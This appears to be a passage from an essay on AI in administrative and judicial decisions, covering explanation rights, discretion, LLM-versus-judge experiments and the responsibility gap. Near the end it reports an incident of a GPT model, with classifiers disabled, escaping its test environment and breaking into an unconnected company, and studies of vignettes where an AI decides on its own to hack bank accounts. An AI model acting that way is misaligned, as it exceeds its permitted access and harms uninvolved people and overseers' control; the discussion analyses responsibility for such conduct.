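The authority could test a refusal letter in the same way. Suppose a language model refuses our tenant's claim on the stated ground that her former partner's income takes the household over the limit. The authority could remove the partner from the file, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the model now approves the claim. It could also test other households with the same income but different names, streets and writing styles, which the model should still refuse. If the results do not match the stated reason, the letter is wrong about how the authority treats claims.

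Some models would probably fail. In another case from Karvonen and colleagues, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the request contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "love" in place of "hooked on", the story remained a comedy. If a benefit decision depended on wording in this way, two tenants with identical circumstances could get different results, and no respectable reason could justify both. The researchers trained models to predict better whether a given change would alter their own behaviour, and the improvement extended to types of prompt not used in the training. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results.

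The scoring model never departs from its formula, but a reason short enough for a letter will usually not work as a rule. Our tenant's score of 0.81 comes from a weighted total of 1.45, and the refusal threshold of 0.75 corresponds to a total of 1.10. Suppose that her recent moves added 0.5. Without them, her total would have been 0.95 and her score 0.72, so she would have been paid. "We refused you because you moved recently" is then true in the sense that the moves made the difference. But her neighbour, who scored 0.74, may have moved just as recently and been paid because his other variables were more favourable. The reason in the letter therefore does not commit the authority to refusing other people who have moved. Only the whole formula commits the authority to how it decides other cases, and the formula has 300 weights, too many for any claimant to argue with.

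Cross-examination also works differently. A scoring model cannot answer questions, but an analyst can test it by changing the inputs. A language model can answer any number of questions, but the experiments on suggested answers suggest that a leading question might produce the answer it implies. Rerunning the claim without the disputed fact provides better evidence than anything the model writes about itself.

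A model's conduct can therefore match its stated reasons more or less closely, which is again a difference of degree. A commitment must also hold over time, but a language model deals with each claim afresh unless somebody supplies the earlier decisions, and an update may replace it with a model that behaves differently. Officers also leave, though, and a tribunal would not let the authority ignore its earlier reasons just because the person who wrote them has retired. The authority can adopt a model's reasons as its own, keep a record of them, check new decisions against that record and correct the ones that don't fit. Consistency then rests on the authority's duty to treat like cases alike, whether an officer or a model drafted the letter.

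### Explaining an automated credit assessment

European data protection law already requires explanations of some automated decisions. The main ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she could not afford it. She asked how the agency had reached that result. It told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and claimed that the rest was a trade secret.

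An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the agency provided nothing further and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. When CK challenged that decision, a second court noticed that the information the agency had given her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, whereas the assessment behind the refusal of her contract had found her not creditworthy. The agency had apparently explained a different result from the one used to refuse her.

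The Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough. The company must provide it however complex the system is. For a credit profile, a national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. The explanation is meant to let the person express her point of view and contest the decision.

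The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied a person access whenever disclosure would reveal a trade secret. A company that relies on secrecy must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The ruling fits the double-standard argument better than one might expect, since the Court did not ask for the model's inner workings. But the word "actually" means that an explanation of an automated decision must match the process that produced it, not just be plausible. Tribunals, by contrast, do not normally examine an officer's psychology to check that the reason in her letter was her real reason.

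Suppose our tenant lives in an EU country and the authority used the scoring model to refuse her claim with no person involved. The right to an explanation is tied to decisions based solely on automated processing under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation. The authority could not satisfy that right by sending her the list of weights. It also could not send her a sympathetic paragraph about her finances written by a language model, unless somebody had checked that the paragraph described how the scoring model had processed her details. In an adequate letter, the authority might tell her which of her details the model used, that her score was 0.81 and claims above 0.75 are refused, and that with no recent moves her score would have been 0.72 and she would have been paid.

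That letter would give her something to dispute. She could reply that she moved to escape a violent partner, and that entitlement depends on her income and household, not on how often she has moved. Although the explanation would be accurate, the refusal might still be unlawful, because explaining what caused a decision does not justify it. An officer who wanted to refuse her would have had to find a reason that the benefit rules recognise.

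### Algorithms that revise their own rules

In decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, the French Constitutional Council reviewed whether a new data protection law was constitutional. The law allowed public bodies to make decisions about individuals based solely on an algorithm. Its challengers argued that if an algorithm could learn and change its own rules, the administration would no longer know which rules it was applying.

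The Council upheld the law because of its safeguards. An administrative decision had to state that it came from an algorithm, and the administration had to disclose the algorithm's main characteristics on request. If disclosure would reveal a protected secret, the administration could not rely on the algorithm alone. A claimant could ask the administration to reconsider, and the administration could not rely on the algorithm alone when it did so. The law also excluded algorithms that processed sensitive data, such as health information.

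The Council then answered the challengers' point by requiring whoever is in charge of the processing to have sufficient command of the algorithm and its changes to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to her. An administration therefore cannot base decisions solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the administration's control and approval.

This does not ban all machine learning. Our scoring model learned its weights from 50,000 old claims, and the weights then stayed fixed. If the authority tested and approved them before using the model, the model does not revise its own rules in the relevant sense. If the software instead adjusted the weights every night using that day's claims, and nobody approved the changes, the authority could not rely on it alone. A language model that its supplier updates without notice raises a similar problem,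 because the authority would not know that the model had started treating claims differently.

A large neural network with fixed weights might still be too complicated for anyone to say in detail how it dealt with our tenant. It would then fail the Council's requirement, for the third of Burrell's reasons. The Council also described the permitted systems as applying rules and criteria that the administration had defined in advance, and it is debatable whether that description covers weights that software found and officials merely approved. Even the simple scoring model would be ruled out if one of its 300 variables recorded a disability.

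Officers revise their own rules too. After a run of fraudulent claims, an officer may become more suspicious of a certain type of tenancy without telling anyone or fully noticing the change herself. Yet no constitutional court has forbidden officers to decide claims alone. The stricter rule for algorithms is easier to defend by pointing to the scale at which they operate than by claiming that officers understand their own reasoning.

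## Discretion, exceptions and value judgements

Sometimes the usual rule gives a bad result, or the law leaves the result open. Suppose our tenant qualifies for housing benefit but applied six weeks late, because she was hiding from her former partner and could not get to her papers. Under the rules, the authority may accept a late claim if there was a good reason for the delay. The word "may" gives the officer discretion, a legal power to choose between outcomes. The officer has to weigh the tenant's fear against the purpose of the deadline. Many people who would let a machine check an income would want a person to make this decision.

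### Does the decider have to care?

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith gave one reason for that preference in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, which distinguishes reckoning from judgement. Reckoning is calculation with representations, which computers do superbly. Judgement also requires a commitment to the world that the representations are about. An officer with judgement knows that the file only describes a real woman, and that if the description doesn't match her, the file is wrong. The officer checks because she cares about getting it right. Smith thought that no existing system had this commitment and that the research he knew of would not produce a system that did, though he did not claim that no machine ever could.

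The American legal scholar Eugene Volokh takes the opposite view in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He proposes a contest in which a program and, say, ten average judges write opinions in the same ten cases, and a panel of experts evaluates them without knowing who wrote which. He argues that we should accept the program as a judge if its opinions are at least as persuasive as the average judge's. He imagines two such programs: Judge Hal, which is programmed with the rules of law, and Judge Robby, which generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the precedents. If Robby's opinions persuade the panel more often, he thinks it shouldn't matter that only Hal follows rules. Volokh says we want "wise or compassionate judgments rather than wise or compassionate judges", so the panel can also mark the opinions for compassion.

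Smith and Volokh disagree about whether judgement is a quality of the decider or of the decision. Part of this dispute is testable, because a system with no concern for whether its file is true should eventually make worse decisions. But Volokh's contest might not reveal the difference. If one claim in 200 calls for an unusual exception, ten random claims have only about a 5% chance of including one, so a test of judgement would need to include many unusual cases. The panel also sees only what is in the file, and an opinion can be persuasive because it overlooks a question nobody thought to ask.

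### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), a paper on autonomous weapons, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that nobody can write down morality as a complete list of rules, so a machine that follows a list will go wrong somewhere. This argument has less force against systems that learn from examples, since nobody writes a list for them.

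Their other argument would apply even to a machine that always did what a good person would do. They imagine a racist who joins the army in a just war because the invaders belong to an ethnic group he hates. He kills only legitimate targets and follows the rules of war, but there still seems to be something wrong with what he does because he acts out of hatred. A machine has no hatred, but it doesn't act for good reasons either, so the three philosophers think it also lacks something we want from anyone who decides whether to kill.

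Volokh would reply that a judge's oath and sense of honour are valuable only as means to fair and sound results. The dispute is over whether a decider's reasons matter morally once the conduct is right. In administrative law, they matter in some ways. A court may set aside a refusal if the officer acted out of dislike for people from certain streets. But an officer who considers our tenant's reasons properly but feels nothing for her has made a valid decision. Some motives are prohibited under the law, but sympathy isn't required, at least for decisions about benefits, though decisions to kill people may be different.

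### Standing in the other person's place

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, certain judgements should be made only by people who could one day be subject to them. A juror could become a defendant, and a benefits officer could lose her job and need help with the rent. On this argument, AI differs from human decision-makers in kind, however accurate it is, because a model will never be in either position.

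In practice, some people are much more likely than others to face role reversal. A senior judge with a secure salary is unlikely ever to claim housing benefit. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that the judge is still subject to the same law, but the more their argument relies on this formal equality, the less we can infer from it about how carefully anyone will decide.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, people's interests in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for reasoned and individual treatment by the state, and harm to third parties. He finds that none supports a general right. He would usually give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead, which requires the machine to produce accurate probabilities and meet standards of due process, privacy and equal treatment.

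If Huq's list covers everything our tenant has an interest in, a good enough machine could satisfy all of it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson add an interest in being judged by an equal, which no improvement to a machine could satisfy. They and Huq therefore disagree about whether people have that interest however good the decision is, and no experiment could settle the disagreement. Governments have tended to favour human decisions, at least on paper. According to *The right to human decision*, the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States are among those that have endorsed some form of the right, generally review by a person who has the final say.

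### The individual case

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), the computer scientist Reuben Binns discusses a further ideal, individual justice, which means assessing a case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. A machine-learning system can't do this, because it can only assess our tenant by applying patterns from earlier claimants. Huq doubts that human decisions are so different. Officers also rely on experience of similar people, and in the Texas bail study, the answers to a handful of questions were enough to reproduce most of the decisions made by many of the magistrates.

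Strictly speaking, perhaps nobody can respond to one case without generalising, since any reason the officer gives also applies to later claimants. But Binns's ideal does not require that much, and the officer can recognise a consideration that nobody had listed in advance. The scoring model cannot do this, because it has 300 fixed variables and none of them records why a claim was late. A language model that reads the tenant's letter can take a new consideration into account, though perhaps less reliably than a good officer. The scoring model therefore differs from the officer in kind, while the language model may differ only in degree.

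### A war-crimes appeal

Two experiments with American federal judges, since repeated with language models, show how judges and models respond when the law favours one outcome and sympathy another. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 31 judges an appeal adapted from a case at the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an army that attacked civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his help towards those crimes. The judges had an hour to read the agreed facts, both sides' briefs, the tribunal's statute, the trial judgment and one earlier appeal decision.

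The researchers varied the tribunal's earlier decision and the description of the general. In the earlier decision, the tribunal had held either that specific direction was unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction, or that it was necessary, which favoured reversing it. The general was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. His character had no bearing on the legal question. In a follow-up, Spamann and Klöhn gave the same task to 91 law students (*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, 2024).

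Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each of the four versions of the case 25 times. The table shows their regression estimates of how each change affected the chance of upholding the conviction, in percentage points.

| Decider | Precedent favours reversal | Defendant is unsympathetic |
|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | +15 | +35 |
| 91 law students | −32 | +1 |
| GPT-4o, 100 runs | −22 | −6 |

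The judges' 15 points are in the wrong direction but could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the general was remorseful and the precedent favoured conviction. In those cases GPT-4o upheld the conviction 100% of the time, the students 91% and the judges 40%. When Posner and Saran (2025) first posted the study, they described the model as "a formalist judge, not a human judge". A formalist decides by legal rules alone, while a realist thinks that judges also respond to morality, policy and sympathy.

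The 31 judges were spread over four versions, so each figure is based on a handful of people. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so a judge who departed from it broke no rule. GPT-4o could not process a trial judgment of about 164,000 words, so it worked from summaries of the judgment and the precedent. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries may have removed the signs of sympathy, but they also say those signs were in the facts and briefs, which the model received in full.

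They also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. When they told it to consider sympathy because real judges do, it mentioned the general's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as irrelevant. When they told it to be a realist, it still upheld the conviction and gave policy reasons. The general's character did affect its answers when they asked it to assess, as a legal scholar, whether the trial court had been right. But by their account, it agreed with the conviction more often when the general was remorseful, the opposite of what the judges did.

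Posner and Saran then reran the experiment 14 times, using six newer models and different settings for GPT-4o. In 12 of the reruns, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the newest models, differed most from the judges.

### A road accident

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters – Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges an ordinary dispute in which a passenger had suffered pain, disfigurement and other harm worth $750,000 in a car accident. The judges only had to decide whether to apply the law of Kansas, which capped damages of this type at $250,000, or that of Nebraska, which had no cap. The researchers told some judges to imagine that they sat in Wyoming, where a firm rule selects the law of the place of the accident. They told the rest to imagine sitting in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the state with the "most significant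 relationship" to the case, which the researchers took to be the state where both parties lived. They also varied where the accident happened and whether the passenger or the driver was more likeable.

In *Silicon Formalism*, a follow-up accepted in October 2026, Posner and Saran (2026) ran the case 200 times with GPT-5 and then tried other models.

| Decider | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
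| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Sympathy had no clear effect on the judges or on any model. Very different behaviour can also produce a score near 50%. GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the parties' home state, so it was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming.

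The judges' 52% may understate how well they applied the law. Ten of 13 followed the law under the Wyoming rule, compared with 22 of 48 under the South Dakota standard. Posner and Saran point out that the standard lists several factors and arguably allows more than one answer, so some judges whom the researchers counted as wrong may have been using their discretion. The judges may also have disliked the cap, since they applied it in 31% of cases, although the law as the researchers read it required it in 46%. Two judges in Wyoming openly avoided it by invoking a public policy exception.

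But many of the other departures were plain mistakes. In 14 of the 26 South Dakota decisions that the researchers counted as wrong, the judge looked at where the parties lived by the time of the trial, but the standard refers to the time of the accident. The scores don't distinguish a judge who made an exception for a badly injured woman from one who misread the test.

### Strictness as a merit

Posner and Saran are reluctant to conclude that the models are better judges. They argue that GPT-4o decided like the students, so if it were better than the judges, the students would be too. Posner asked an audience in April 2026, "Would you want law students to be judges?", as reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. The argument proves less than it seems to, because students and models can be better than judges at applying a stated rule to agreed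 facts without being better at the rest of a judge's job. Similarly, a newly qualified driver may signal more reliably than a driver with 20 years' experience and still be worse at driving overall.

Realists defend the judges by arguing that departures from the rules spare people absurd or cruel results. Whether they do depends on the type of departure. A judge who thinks damages caps are unjust can say so in an opinion, as the two Wyoming judges did, and the same reason would help any badly injured plaintiff. A higher court can then accept or reject that reason. In the war-crimes appeal, none of the judges mentioned the general's character in their written reasons, although it apparently affected their decisions. Two generals who had given an army the same help could have received different rulings because one was better at expressing regret. We should want any decider to be able to make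 exceptions openly. Unstated favour towards likeable people is a defect, and the models in these experiments mostly lacked it.

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, wrote in The Daily Telegraph in June 2026 that machines should never replace judges. He argued that judges need to empathise with people's "aspirations, their failings and their follies", and that moral and emotional responses are an important part of their work, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. But *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) notes that American judges swear to put aside their feelings towards litigants. The U.S. Supreme Court justice William Brennan, however, thought a judge's passionate responses were both inevitable and desirable, according to a post on The Volokh Conspiracy that quotes him.

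Both sides have a point, because empathy can inform a decision or bias it. An officer who can imagine hiding from a violent man will realise that the tenant could not go home for her payslips, which is relevant to whether she had a good reason for applying late, whereas the officer's liking for her is irrelevant. The war-crimes experiment tested only whether deciders would let sympathy influence a question to which it was legally irrelevant, so we can't infer from it how well a model would use discretion if the law required it to consider hardship.

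Sumption also predicted that people would accept an unfavourable decision less readily from a machine than from a person. This may well be true now, but it depends on public attitudes, which can change.

The models' uniformity is a more lasting concern. The South Dakota standard may allow two answers, but GPT-5 gave the same one every time, while the judges were divided. When judges disagree, appeal courts hear the arguments on both sides and can develop the law. Posner told his audience that in close cases he wants a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it". If a single model settled every close case the same way, one choice between values would in effect apply to the whole country without anyone having debated it.

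### Section 35a

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. These limits apply regardless of how well machines decide. An authority has discretion when the legal conditions are met and it may choose what to do. It has a margin of assessment when the law states a condition in open terms and the courts largely accept the authority's view of whether the facts meet it, as they do with examination marks. A vague word alone does not create such a margin, because German courts normally decide for themselves what the word covers.

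Under this test, whether a machine may decide alone depends on the type of decision, not on how capable the machine is. A crude program may calculate a fee, but even an excellent language model may not decide alone whether to waive a deadline. Like the lines that Holmes defended, this line rests on a recognised contrast between decisions with one lawful answer and decisions with several.

There is a practical reason for drawing the line there. The scoring model could learn from old claims because investigators had established who qualified. Investigators cannot establish in the same way which late claims the authority should have accepted. The records would show only which ones the officers accepted, so a model trained on them would learn the officers' habits, including any unfair ones.

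In *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, Lina Alrawashdeh (2023) distinguishes original decisions, such as a university's choice of admissions criteria, from derivative ones, such as a tutor's decision about which applicants meet those criteria. She would reserve only original decisions for people, though she admits that the two kinds often mix. In her scheme, judges make derivative decisions because they apply laws that others wrote, and so presumably do benefits officers. The German provision is stricter because it also accounts for the choices that someone applying another person's rule may still have to make.

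### The line in a housing benefit claim

Applied to our tenant, section 35a would divide her claim into parts:

- Calculating the benefit from her income, rent and household size leaves no choice, so software could do it if a legal provision allowed automation.
- Whether her former partner still lives with her may be hard to find out, but it is a question of fact. Section 35a would not require a person to answer it.
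- Whether to accept her late claim is a matter of discretion, so an officer would have to decide.
- If the authority had once overpaid her and the law allowed it to waive repayment, that choice would also be an officer's.

The second item shows a weakness in the rule. The scoring model estimates how likely it is that the tenant doesn't qualify, without checking where the partner lives. Section 35a does not prevent an authority from using a poor method on a question with one right answer, so the tenant would have to rely on other law, such as the authority's duty to investigate the facts.

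The authority also cannot avoid section 35a by programming its software to reject every late claim, because German courts treat an authority's failure to use its discretion as a legal error. Having an officer approve whatever a model proposes raises a similar problem, and courts have begun to consider it in cases where judges used AI.

A real claim for housing benefit in Germany would come under the Social Code, which has a more permissive rule. An authority may fully automate a decision unless there is reason for an official to deal with the case individually. It must also take into account relevant facts that the claimant reports and the automated process would miss. Our tenant's letter about her former partner is such a reason, but a person or the software has to detect it. If she writes it in a free-text box that the software does not process, her claim will look like any other late claim,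 and no officer will learn that there was an exception to consider.

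## Who can answer for a decision

Suppose a gifted twelve-year-old learns the housing benefit rules and applies them as accurately as any officer. The authority still couldn't let her decide claims and expect her to answer to the people she wrongly refused. Her reasoning is sound, but she has no salary to lose and no money to pay compensation, and most of us would think it unfair to blame a child for a family's eviction.

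One can therefore believe that people and machines reason alike and still hold that only people can be responsible for the result. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* excludes AI systems from moral responsibility because they cannot choose to act otherwise, not because they reason badly. Whether they lack that choice is open to doubt, since a language model can refuse a request and philosophers have long disagreed about what a free choice requires. The exclusion is easier to defend on the ground that the model, unlike the officer, has no stake in the outcome.

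This would cause little trouble if a person could always be held responsible instead, but philosophers have disagreed for more than 20 years about whether that is so.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the principle that responsibility requires control, which means that people must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual in effect passes control from the manufacturer to the operator, because it describes what the machine will do. For example, you are responsible if you burn down your house while using a candle properly, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

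Learning machines don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to the traffic in the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. No operator told the lift to ignore him. The manufacturer can say that the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory. The error isn't a defect in the usual sense either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

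Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to a future weapon that selects its own targets. It bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a malfunction. The programmers built the weapon to make choices they could not predict, and may have warned the army of this risk. The commanding officer sent it into battle but did not choose the target. If neither is responsible, the remaining candidate is the weapon itself. Sparrow argues that we could hold it responsible only if we could punish it, and that nothing we did to it would be punishment unless it could suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are too immature to bear the responsibility themselves.

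Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. Some systems learn or choose for themselves, and so cause harms that no maker or user could foresee or prevent.
3. No maker or user is responsible for those harms (from 1 and 2).
4. The systems are not responsible either, because we cannot punish something that cannot suffer.
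5. Nobody is responsible for those harms (from 3 and 4).
6. It is wrong to fight a war with a type of weapon if there is typically nobody to hold responsible for the people it kills.
7. It is wrong to use such weapons in war (from 5 and 6).

Matthias thinks society can't do without learning machines and so must change its moral practice and its laws. That may be true of a lift system serving 90 floors, but a housing authority has officers who could decide the claims, so if it uses a model instead, somebody chose to take the risk. The argument also fits our scoring model rather badly, because the model's weights stay fixed after training.

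### Punishment, explanation and prevention

Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) describes a gap that compensation would not fill. People who have suffered harm look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment, and many legal and moral philosophers think they are right to. As robots cause more of the harm, people will keep looking for someone to punish, but the robots are unlikely to meet the conditions for deserving it. Our tenant might receive full compensation for the loss of her home and still feel that somebody ought to be punished. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at driverless vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

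But a desire to punish does not show that anybody deserves punishment. If a storm had destroyed the tenant's home, we would not say that justice required a culprit. Danaher's argument is more convincing as a warning about what people may do when they can't find a culprit, such as blame whichever employee was nearest to the machine.

Later philosophical work divides the responsibility gap into four, and only the first concerns blame. In the tenant's case, they would look like this:

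- A culpability gap: the refusal was wrong, but nobody deserves blame for it.
- A moral accountability gap: the officer who works with the model can't explain to the tenant what she herself did, or why.
- A public accountability gap: the authority can't explain its decisions to a tribunal or to the public.
- An active responsibility gap: the engineers and managers don't know what they are supposed to do to prevent wrongful refusals, or have no means or motive to do it.

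These gaps can occur separately. An authority using a simple, readable formula could explain every refusal, and there might still be nobody to blame for a particular mistake. In Robodebt, anyone could work out what the calculation did, and the officials who ignored warnings about it were open to blame, but they did not act on their duty to prevent the harm. Training and clear job descriptions might close the fourth gap, but they would not help a tenant whose claim the model has already refused.

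### Employers, parents and dog owners

Premise 1 is false as a claim about legal liability, because vicarious and strict liability can both apply to someone who was not at fault. The premise is more plausible as a claim about moral blame. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, so he overstates the threat to the law.

Even there, responsibility depends a good deal on what a person has to foresee. MacIntosh (2017) points out that we have long delegated tasks to agents we do not directly control, and that morality and law already regulate such relations well. On this view, robots raise little that is philosophically new except the question of when the technology is good enough for us to delegate to it responsibly. An employer with 100 officers knows that some of them will mishandle claims, even if she can't predict which officers or which claims, and we can blame her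 if she hired carelessly or never checked their work.

Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote. He says that even if we know that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, this doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to settle who is responsible. This is his main disagreement with his critics. If premise 1 requires people to foresee the particular harm, it would excuse most employers as well as most users of AI. If people only have to foresee harm of that kind, premise 2 becomes much harder to defend, because an authority that has tested its model knows roughly how many mistakes to expect.

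Dog owners are a closer comparison than employers. An employer is normally liable because an employee has done something wrong, but a model that can't be responsible can't do wrong in that sense. A dog that bites someone isn't guilty of anything either, but many legal systems make its owner pay for the bite, and we blame an owner who let a dangerous dog off the lead.

Comparisons with parents have been used to support opposite conclusions. Sparrow says that blaming programmers for an autonomous system would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, compares developers to parents who let a 15-year-old drive the family car and are liable even though they can't fully control it from the passenger seat. Hilbert's comparison is better for most present systems, because the housing authority can monitor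 its model, change the threshold or switch the model off, while parents have no such control over a grown-up child. Sparrow's comparison would fit a weapon that nobody could recall.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war, but propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept that responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". They reject premise 1 because they think a person can become responsible by agreeing to be, even without control. The director of our housing authority could similarly sign a statement accepting responsibility for all the model's refusals. That would answer Sparrow's worry about unfairness to the officer, at least if the director were free to decline, and it would give her a strong reason to test the model first. It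 would not make her guilty of a mistake she had taken every care to avoid, just as someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to repay it if the friend doesn't, but isn't guilty of borrowing recklessly.

### Following the intention

Hilbert's article goes further than these comparisons by tracing human choices through an entire machine-learning system. Somebody must decide what the software should optimise before training can begin, and people make more choices at each later stage. Hilbert distinguishes five layers, which we can apply to the 1,000 seasonal workers whose irregular wages caused our model's errors.

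| Layer | What people choose | In the case of the seasonal workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What the system optimises | Engineers told the software to reduce total error, so a group making up 1% of claimants hardly affected the result |
| 1. Training | Data, design and corrections | The old claims included few seasonal workers |
| 2. Deployment | Setting, users and safeguards | The authority set the threshold and let refusals go out unread |
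| 3. Use | Instructions and inputs | A clerk entered wages month by month, with no note about seasonal work |
| 4. Continuing care | Monitoring and correction | Managers did not look into the complaints |

Nobody listed in the table meant to refuse people who qualified, but Hilbert argues that responsibility doesn't require intending the particular result. Someone who makes a fair die chooses that any of six numbers can come up, though not which one does. Likewise, a developer chooses a process that will produce a certain range of outputs, and how much blame the developer deserves depends on how specific the intention was and how foreseeable that category of harm was.

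One of Hilbert's examples is a July 2026 incident in which the operator of a GPT model disabled its safety classifiers to measure its hacking ability, and asked it only to score well on a security test. The model escaped from its test environment and used stolen credentials to break into an unconnected company, in about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days. Nobody had told it to do this. But people had set the goal and removed the safeguards, and it is hard to argue that a break-in was an unforeseeable result.

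Hilbert therefore rejects premise 2, the claim that these systems cause harms no one can foresee or control. In Hilbert's view, the chain of intention would break only if a system replaced its own objectives with ones that did not derive from any human input, and no existing system can do that. If one AI system supplies the training signal for another, the chain gets longer but still leads back to people.

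This works well where somebody was careless, as in every row of the table. But intention is not the same as fault. Imagine that the engineers chose a sensible objective, the data were good, the authority checked refusals and a rare mistake still got through. We could trace it back to a series of intentional choices, all of them reasonable. Hilbert partly deals with such cases by suggesting pooled funds like the American scheme for vaccine injuries. About 60% of that scheme's awards come from settlements, in which officials do not have to conclude that a vaccine was the cause. A fund of that sort would compensate the tenant without showing that anyone was to blame, so it closes a gap in liability and leaves the culpability gap open. Hilbert also admits that it is hard to divide responsibility among several companies and to prove fault inside an opaque model. (Hilbert has given expert evidence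 in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, and discloses this as a competing interest.)

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, disagrees both with those who want to halt AI because of the gap and with those who hope to bridge it. He argues that moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process that can take in new kinds of technology. Holding someone responsible can mean demanding an answer, correcting their behaviour or punishing them, and we can do something like the first two with a machine. This challenges premise 4, which makes punishment the test of whether a machine can be responsible. We could ask a language model why it refused a claim and retrain it if the answer was bad. But the experiments on models' explanations showed that its answer may not be true, and retraining is more like repairing a machine than blaming a wrongdoer. Tigard's account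 leaves fewer cases in which nothing can be held responsible in any sense, but it does not give Danaher's victims the culprit they are looking for.

The critics have a good case against a general responsibility gap. Most of the harms that Matthias and Sparrow describe come from risks that somebody knowingly took, and we can ask whether that person was right to take them. A smaller set of harms happen even though everyone took proper care. Such accidents also happen without AI, as Matthias acknowledges with the example of a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars rover in a sandstorm. We don't look for someone to blame in those cases, and society bears the loss. The remaining worry is that if machines make many more of our decisions, there could be many more such accidents.

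### Blaming the user, the AI and the developer

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments on how ordinary people divide responsibility. Participants in Britain and the United States read about an AI system that hacked hundreds of bank accounts after an exchange with a user called Henry Brown. They rated each party separately, from 0 to 100, on how far it had caused the losses and how much blame it deserved, so a higher score for one party did not require a lower one for another. Each experiment recruited between 50 and 160 people, and each person read one version of the story.

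The table gives the average ratings for cause, then blame, in six of the versions.

| Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 82 / 87 | 62 / 47 | not mentioned |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack | 51 / 50 | 80 / 74 | not mentioned |
| User mentions his political plans, AI decides to seek money and to hack | 48 / 49 | 78 / 73 | not mentioned |
| User orders the hacking, developer had ignored a warning from tests | 86 / 88 | 54 / 49 | 78 / 78 |
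| User asks for money, AI decides to hack, developer had not tested properly | 38 / 36 | 73 / 68 | 82 / 82 |
| User asks for money, AI described as a language model plus a tool that acts | 25 / 28 | model 69 / 70, tool 78 / 79 | not mentioned |

Participants held whoever had decided on the hacking mainly responsible. They readily blamed an AI system, but they blamed a person more for the same decision. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI asked for money and Henry decided to hack the bank, he scored 93 for cause and 94 for blame, compared with 80 and 74 for the AI in that position. It made almost no difference whether the AI had chosen only the method or the goal as well.

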